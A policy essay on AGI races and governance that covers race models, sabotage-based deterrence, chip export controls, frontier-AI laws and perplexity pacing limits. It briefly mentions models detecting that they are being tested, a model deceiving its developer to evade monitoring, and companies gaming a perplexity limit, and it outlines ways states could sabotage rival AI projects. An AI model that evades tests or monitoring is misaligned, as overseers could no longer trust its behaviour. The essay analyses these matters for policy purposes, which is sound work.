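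Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident, since AI might learn to find submarines and mobile launchers. Fearon has the better argument about invasion, because an attacker that missed a single submarine could lose several cities. But states without nuclear weapons lack this protection. And, as Mueller points out, leaders act on what they believe about a technology. If they wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise their missiles, they might still attack.

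### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

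A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others are doing. With n teams, the choice depends on what they know:

- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en).
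- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case s cannot exceed 1. These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
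| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster likelier. So does a lower µ, because cutting precautions then has more effect on who wins. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams have no idea where they stand, because each then gains only a little by cutting precautions. A leader that knows a hostile rival is just behind has to cut them to stay in front, and with a lead of 0.3 the highest safety level it can keep is 0.3. The last row shows an exception among the informed cases, where low enmity can make full openness safer than each team knowing only its own strength.

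Armstrong and colleagues wrote that AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers in 2026 can compare their models on public benchmarks within days of release, which puts them nearer the right-hand side of the table. But the model is too simple to give real probabilities. It leaves out treaties and sabotage, and it keeps enmity fixed from the start, so learning about a rival can never make a team less afraid of it.

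### Whether waiting or racing is more dangerous

In the papers by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how the expectation of AGI affects relations between states. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are to it. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with similar uncertainty from 1945 to 1962 and had repeated crises, including over Berlin and Cuba. AI progress is even harder to observe than missiles because much of it consists of private code and data. Kreps therefore argues that reaching AGI quickly and openly could make the world more stable. AGI might also help leaders foresee how an enemy would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

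Brundage thinks the race itself is the danger because competitors cut corners. By 2025 AI companies were giving outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier some had held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. One of the crises Brundage expects is a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to one another so fast that the fighting escalates before people understand what is happening.

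A faster approach to AGI shortens the dangerous period but may make each month of it more dangerous. Suppose a slow approach lasts five years with a 1% risk of war each month, for a total risk of about 45%. A one-year race with a monthly risk of 4% would be safer, as Kreps argues, with a total risk of 39%, but at 6% a month the total would be 52% and Brundage would be right. Nobody knows the real figures. Kreps also assumes a longer wait, of 15 to 30 years for full AGI, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

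Brundage has the stronger evidence, since companies have already shortened their testing, although states may not behave the same way. Kreps's proposal needs rivals to be open with each other while they race, and Kreps admits that a state might gain by staying secret while the others disclose. But governments can be open without racing. They could proceed slowly and tell each other about their safety measures and the scale of their training runs, which would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps and avoid the haste that worries Brundage.

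### Racing to win

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended that the United States race to acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners approved USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for this purpose. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and their supplies would get a "DX" rating, which gives orders national priority. The commission defines AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to AI that does most cognitive work at human level.

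Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. Being first is a good reason to race only if the leader's advantage lasts and the leader can control what it has built.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who also want the United States to be competitive in AI, oppose a Manhattan Project. They argue that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would not wait passively for the result. An announced race could also change China's estimate of the danger. If the project raised Chinese leaders' estimate of the chance of a decisive American lead from 10% to 30%, they would cross the 20% threshold in the example. A year later, Congress instead created the Pentagon's steering committee on future AI.

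### Deterrence by sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others with AI should expect them to disable its project before it succeeds.

A state's response would start with spying. If its spies found a threatening project, the state might pay an insider to corrupt the training data, or hack the system so that the finished model worked badly. It could then openly attack the data centre's cooling equipment or a nearby power station. If all that failed, it could bomb the data centre itself or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

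Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the situation between the great powers, because AI projects are hard to protect. Putting a huge data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

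*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow both sides, which is better than both speeding up, but argues that threatening sabotage could lead to a military conflict. It also argues that deterrence would probably only delay the most advanced AI. Better security against theft would weaken milder forms of deterrence, and if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would make every crisis far more dangerous.

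Secrecy also makes it hard to tell an attack from an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks partly because training runs often fail on their own, so the victim may not suspect anything. But a state that doesn't suspect an attack has received no warning, and one whose training run fails by accident may blame an enemy that did nothing. A nuclear explosion doesn't have this ambiguity. States would also have to agree on which projects are threatening, and they have no shared test for that.

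Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a prediction than as a policy. States that feel threatened will probably try to sabotage each other's AI, and rules that keep this from becoming a war would be useful. It is uncertain whether the threat of sabotage would make any state hold back its own AI development.

### Negotiating limits

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss the idea of voluntarily halting AI development once systems gain capabilities such as hacking, because armed forces want those capabilities. Without a way to verify the halt, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

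Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that military AI is hard to check because it is often identical to civilian AI, and an inspection thorough enough to tell the two apart would reveal a great deal about the other side's army and economy. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI distinguishable, for instance by requiring it to run on separate hardware. Companies would have a reason to join if the cartel's members bought only from firms that followed its rules.

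Brundage is more hopeful about inspecting AI itself, because training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips and only a few companies make them. Inspectors could track the chips somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks nuclear material. Because a chip's location doesn't show what it is used for, they would also need tools that confirm how a data centre is used without exposing its secrets, and those tools need more research.

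Narrow agreements look more achievable than a general halt to AI development. Neither the United States nor China gains if the other loses control of an AI or if terrorists steal a model that can design a virus. Their presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) similarly call for enough stability among rivals to give them time to prepare to live with advanced AI. Such agreements would reduce the danger of particular accidents but would not settle which country leads in AI.

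### Is China racing for AGI?

The argument for the United States racing to build AGI is much stronger if China is already doing so. Jacob Helberg, another of the commissioners, said in a story carried by the broker XM that "China is racing towards AGI", but the public evidence supports a less specific claim.

The introduction to the USCC's report describes massive Chinese subsidies for high-tech manufacturing, meant to make the country self-sufficient and dominant in key sectors, including AI, aircraft, batteries and robots. RAND Europe reports that Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. A government could do all of this to increase exports and depend less on American suppliers, even if it didn't expect AGI.

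Recent Chinese official documents also emphasise the use of AI. Cowhig's *2026* (2026), a post on a blog that translates Chinese texts, highlights the State Council's 2025 opinions on an "AI+" initiative and a 2026 set of opinions on applying and developing AI agents. This emphasis fits a plan to spread AI through the economy better than a rush to build AGI, though a government with a secret AGI programme would not publish its plans.

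Chips are China's main constraint. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, a fifth as much. RAND Europe estimates that the computation used for training grows about fivefold a year, so a country that could devote a fifth as much to its largest model would be roughly a year behind, other things being equal. China is therefore close enough to worry American officials but badly placed to win a race that depends on computing power.

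Mueller suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies find out what works and then using it more effectively. In that case, it would want to steal their research but not to stop it. If China instead concentrated its scarce chips on a few enormous training runs and left its factories and online services short of them, that would be much better evidence of a race than its total spending. For now, China is clearly competing for leadership in AI, but it is not clear that its leaders are racing for AGI.

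### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that such exports would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. Both are possible with narrow AI, such as facial recognition software.

The controls then widened, though not steadily. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that in January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and controlled the weights of some models. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

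In January 2026, a year after the Diffusion Rule, the US government began deciding case by case whether to allow sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse (BIS, 2026). It justified the change by the security benefits of American leadership in AI, though American leadership had previously been a reason to restrict chips. A government convinced that AGI was near, and that computing power would decide who got it first, would hardly have made these sales easier.

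By May the government was closing gaps again. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report that BIS issued guidance on a Sunday, a rare step, to make clear that companies headquartered in China need a licence even for their operations abroad. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres that other firms owned. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, addresses this by requiring a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

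The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million in the units BIS uses to rate chips, or about 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule. It applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. The rule also introduces licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. It formally abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

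BIS (2026) refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", using the government's new name for AI in general. The stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using remote access to avoid the existing controls. BIS does not mention AGI in its official reasons. Morrison Foerster sees a broader aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier models, both military and civilian. Officials probably care so much about those models partly because they expect AI to get much better. But the controls would also make sense to someone who never expected AGI and only wanted to slow a military rival.

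Export controls that slow China now could also make a later agreement harder to reach and verify. RAND Europe reports that China is working faster to produce its own AI chips. Brundage warns that two separate supply chains would make it harder to track the world's computing power and would give the United States and China less reason to negotiate.

### Middle powers

Most countries cannot build a frontier model, and advice to them is mainly about keeping access to other countries' AI without becoming wholly dependent on it. RAND Europe has proposed an AGI preparedness report, to be ready within months, that would set out which capabilities the European Union can buy from partners and which it must control itself. Europe has only about 5% of global AI computing capacity, and its models are six to twelve months behind those of the United States and China.

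Europe's best bargaining tool is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the United States denied Europeans access to its best models, Europe could in theory threaten to withhold these machines. RAND Europe doubts that this would be easy, because the EU depends on consensus, which slows its response in a crisis, and because defence and intelligence remain national matters. It considers Britain's AI Security Institute a more practical example, because a government with its own experts does not have to rely on a company's claims about what a model can do.

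Middle powers are also choosing which groups to join. By June 2026, 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Countries that rely on one side's chips can have their access restricted by that side's security rules, as happened to Malaysia and Brazil in November, when the United States began requiring licences for chips sent there.

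### The first UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. Its four themes were the opportunities AI brings, unequal access to AI, safety, and human rights, and none was specifically about states trying to develop AGI.

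The UN had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The EU asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

A UN panel of 40 experts presented its first report there. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence about AI's risks is clear. But its chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

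Some participants in a later discussion saw the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The forum has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Such a forum can spread a shared understanding of the risks, which any serious negotiation would need, but it has no power over the countries that own most of the computers.

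### Bargains that must come early

Some deals between states are possible only while nobody knows which will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise now that, if it gets there first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

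A guaranteed 20% share and a 20% chance of getting everything give a country the same share on average, so its preference depends on how much each additional percentage point is worth. The first part of its share covers security and food supply, and the last part adds much less. If the value of a share is the square root of its percentage, for example, the guaranteed 20% is worth about 4.5. Getting everything is worth 10, so a 20% chance of it is worth only 2.

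Two equal rivals could do better still by agreeing to split the gains equally. A guaranteed half is worth 7.1, while a 50% chance of everything is worth 5. A state would refuse the deal only if it thought it had more than a 71% chance of winning. Refusal becomes more likely as one side pulls ahead, and two overconfident governments could both refuse from the start. After the race, an equal split would only reduce the winner's share from one worth 10 to one worth 7.1.

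It would be hard to make the winner keep its promise, because no court could enforce the deal against a state with superintelligence. Even now, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but a ban is very hard to verify and enforce. They expect advanced AI to make binding agreements easier, for example by checking compliance without revealing secrets, but that help might come too late for this deal.

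A state risks little by promising to share the wealth from AGI if it can go on developing AI as before. Slowing down or opening data centres to inspectors is much riskier, because a state that complies while its rival cheats may lose the race. It would therefore need evidence before the race ends that its rival is complying, such as tracked chips or a shared ability to switch off the largest training runs. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still let the loser deter an invasion, a promise to respect its borders would be more credible than a promise to share the wealth, and might need less outside enforcement.

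## How are governments writing rules for systems that do not yet exist?

States that cannot agree on limits to AI can still make domestic rules, and several have. Their drafters have to decide when a rule applies before anyone has seen the systems it is for. A law on car exhaust can limit each pollutant because engineers know what exhaust contains. A law on future AI needs a trigger, a fact that brings a model or its developer under the rule, and drafters have to guess which fact will indicate how dangerous a system is.

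Some of the terms needed in laws for future AI systems have no settled meaning yet. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements and definitions that do not exist. Experts have not agreed on how to test for self-improvement, loss of control or even help with biological weapons. The framework left the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, to develop the methods later with the companies it was measuring. Several of the framework's duties depended on the undefined term "severe risk". Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

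Drafters have mainly used three triggers:

| Trigger | When a regulator can apply it | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | An efficient model with dangerous abilities |
| Demonstrated capability | Once there is a model to test | An ability that nobody tested for or that the tests missed |
| The developer's size | At any time | A dangerous model from a company with small sales |

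### Computing power

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. For the usual kind of language model, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers the model learns) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The company then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards good results. The Act counts all the training together, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

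The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other criteria, such as its test results or its number of business users.

This trigger is useful because a company can calculate the number before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But as algorithms improve, models need less computation to reach the same abilities. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, as RAND Europe estimates, a model that would have needed 10²⁵ operations in August 2024, when the Act came into force, needed only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model without triggering the presumption,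 unless the EU had cut the threshold to a ninth of its original level.

The US threshold has also become outdated. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set it at 10²⁶ training operations, which California later adopted. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year fell below this threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects this to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

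David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has the opposite worry. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that a draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. This is plausible, because if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. McCandlish and Sacks can both be right, because a fixed threshold can exclude dangerous models and include many harmless ones.

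Falling computing needs also affect plans for international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that McCandlish's figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training. BackslashN worries that this weakens *Plan A*, the proposed US-China deal, which assumes that inspectors can monitor every group of chips large enough to build a dangerous model. Under the same assumptions about chips, 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, while 10²⁵ would occupy only 2,900, which are much easier to hide.

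### Capability and size

A capability trigger is based directly on the dangerous things a model can do, so improvements in efficiency do not make it obsolete. But developers have to build a model before anyone can test it, and it could be stolen before the tests are done. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the capability or the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

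Size thresholds are mainly useful for sparing small companies the cost of compliance, which answers much of Sacks's objection. But size does not measure how capable a developer's models are or whether the developer could do harm. California's law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing on sale would fall below that line, however capable its models were.

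### If-then commitments

AI companies wrote capability triggers into their own policies before legislators did. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to adopt a specific safeguard if a model shows a certain capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify these capabilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about building or releasing a model.

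One kind of test simulates a threat from beginning to end. For biological weapons, testers might ask novices to carry out a harmless version of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it. Somebody still has to decide whether an increase of 15 percentage points is enough to require the safeguard.

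Results are often uncertain, so a commitment also needs a rule for what to do when they are. Anthropic's policy required stronger security and stricter limits on use for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with those protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had this capability, although it had not established that it did.

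A company in a close race could resolve such a doubt the other way. It chooses which capability to test, runs the test, interprets the result, and can rewrite its policy afterwards. A law can limit this freedom by making the company publish its commitments and penalising it for breaking them.

### The laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Every developer must document its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models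 that were on sale before the duties began.

European law comes closest to the company frameworks in a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the systemic-risk duties. Developers that sign the code define levels of risk, mostly by capability, and decide which safeguards each level requires. They also estimate when their models will reach the next level, so forecasting future AI has become part of how they comply with the law.

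California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers above a set revenue threshold must publish and follow a framework that explains how they will recognise and respond to capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. Developers choose their own capability thresholds, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

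New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law has no such ban. The amended law largely follows California's, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. But developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and repeated violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million.

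These laws combine duties about harm that AI does now with duties about what it may become able to do:

| Clause | Present harm or expected capability? |
|---|---|
| EU: copyright policy and summary of training data | Present harm |
| EU: documentation for regulators and for firms that use the model | Mostly present harm |
| EU: testing for systemic risks and reducing them | Mostly expected capability |
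| EU: protection against theft | Mostly expected capability |
| EU: reports of serious incidents | Present harm |
| California and New York: published safety framework | Expected capability |
| California and New York: report on each new frontier model | Both |
| California and New York: reports of safety incidents | Mostly present harm |
| California: summaries of catastrophic risk from models in internal use | Expected capability |
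| California: protection for whistleblowers | Both |

California's law defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it even if the law had a lower computing-power threshold.

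A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the EU's rules, but at most $1 million per violation under California's. In California, publicity probably matters more than the fine, because employees, journalists and customers can hold a company to the promises it publishes.

### The United States in 2026

The Trump administration began by removing rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that a January 2025 order directed officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, and that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 relied on a hands-off policy to win a race with China. In 2026 the administration changed course several times within five months, without any new law from Congress.

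Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and in May many of the other leading laboratories agreed to do the same. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, thought voluntary testing was enough. It argued that companies could share models with new capabilities a few weeks early, which would give the government time to respond without any new powers. It warned that an official with the power to block a release would eventually use that power for political ends.

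On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify for review, and give the government access up to 30 days before release. Review therefore depended on a model's capability, as measured by a benchmark the public could not see.

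The order rules out mandatory licensing. As Just Security points out, the president could not have imposed it without authority from Congress, and the order cited none. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nonetheless presents the benchmark as the foundation a mandatory system would need, because it could measure when a model had become dangerous.

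On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both models returned on July 1.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, apparently prompted the decision. The decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The legal basis was also weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that the Commerce Department had previously said that potential access to information that does not yet exist is not an export. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a separate export category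 for model weights, but the administration had abandoned it.

OpenAI was next, confirming on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. In early November, it was still refusing to release information about the framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* also calls it a licensing system in practice.

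In June, the government decided who could use two companies' models, which can fairly be called "licensing." But the conditions of a normal licensing system are public, so a company can plan for them and challenge an unfair refusal. While the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell what would trigger a restriction or whether the government treats rival companies alike.

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general.

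Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies promised:

- Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including checks that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

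The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions possible future laws. It does not need a precise trigger, since each company decides how to carry out its own promises. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it as only "a start". The promise of outside audits is worth something, since they were one of the few measures that both the *AI 2027* group and the "normal technology" group wanted, but there is no penalty for a company that hires a lenient auditor.

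On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force has no statutory powers, so it depends on the companies' cooperation about as much as CAISI did in May.

### The companies' proposals on pacing

In November the companies began to discuss a stricter kind of limit, one on how capable a model may become. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

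At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average loss over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Perplexity is e^L when the logarithms are natural. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. A lower score is better.

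On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

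This has the form of an if-then commitment, but a general score triggers it rather than a named danger. It could therefore apply to abilities that nobody has thought to test for, unlike a list of forbidden capabilities.

Such a limit could matter soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the measurements come from a small set of text from OpenAI's own code.

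On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a broader version of the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence, which here means AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

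*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive of an idea that other companies could develop, but it is true that no one is bound by such limits today.

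Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss measures pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

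Such a limit could miss a lot, as OpenAI's own models show. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are also close together on OpenAI's graph, despite being almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, the limit would have stopped very little of what OpenAI achieved before late 2025.

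Gaming the measure would be simple in principle. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite, and the model looks very bad. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

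Even honest companies could get scores that are not comparable. Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other divides it into 160, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, and the second company's model appears much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this particular problem.

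A limit on pretraining would also affect later training, and that effect is harder to fix. Anthropic points out, as Lorica reports, that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the time to find better training methods, which could produce a sudden jump in capability if the limit loosened or a company broke it. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the limit.

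They would still adopt the limit, with a competent outside adjudicator, because it would gain some time and set a precedent for stricter standards. This seems right if companies treat perplexity as one measure among several. If perplexity were the only limit, it would mostly change how companies make their models more capable.

### What the early rules gained

The EU drafted its AI rules early and still had to rewrite them before they became law. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no special rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during negotiations, and legislators added the duties that now apply to its developer. Because the bill already existed, they could do this without starting again.

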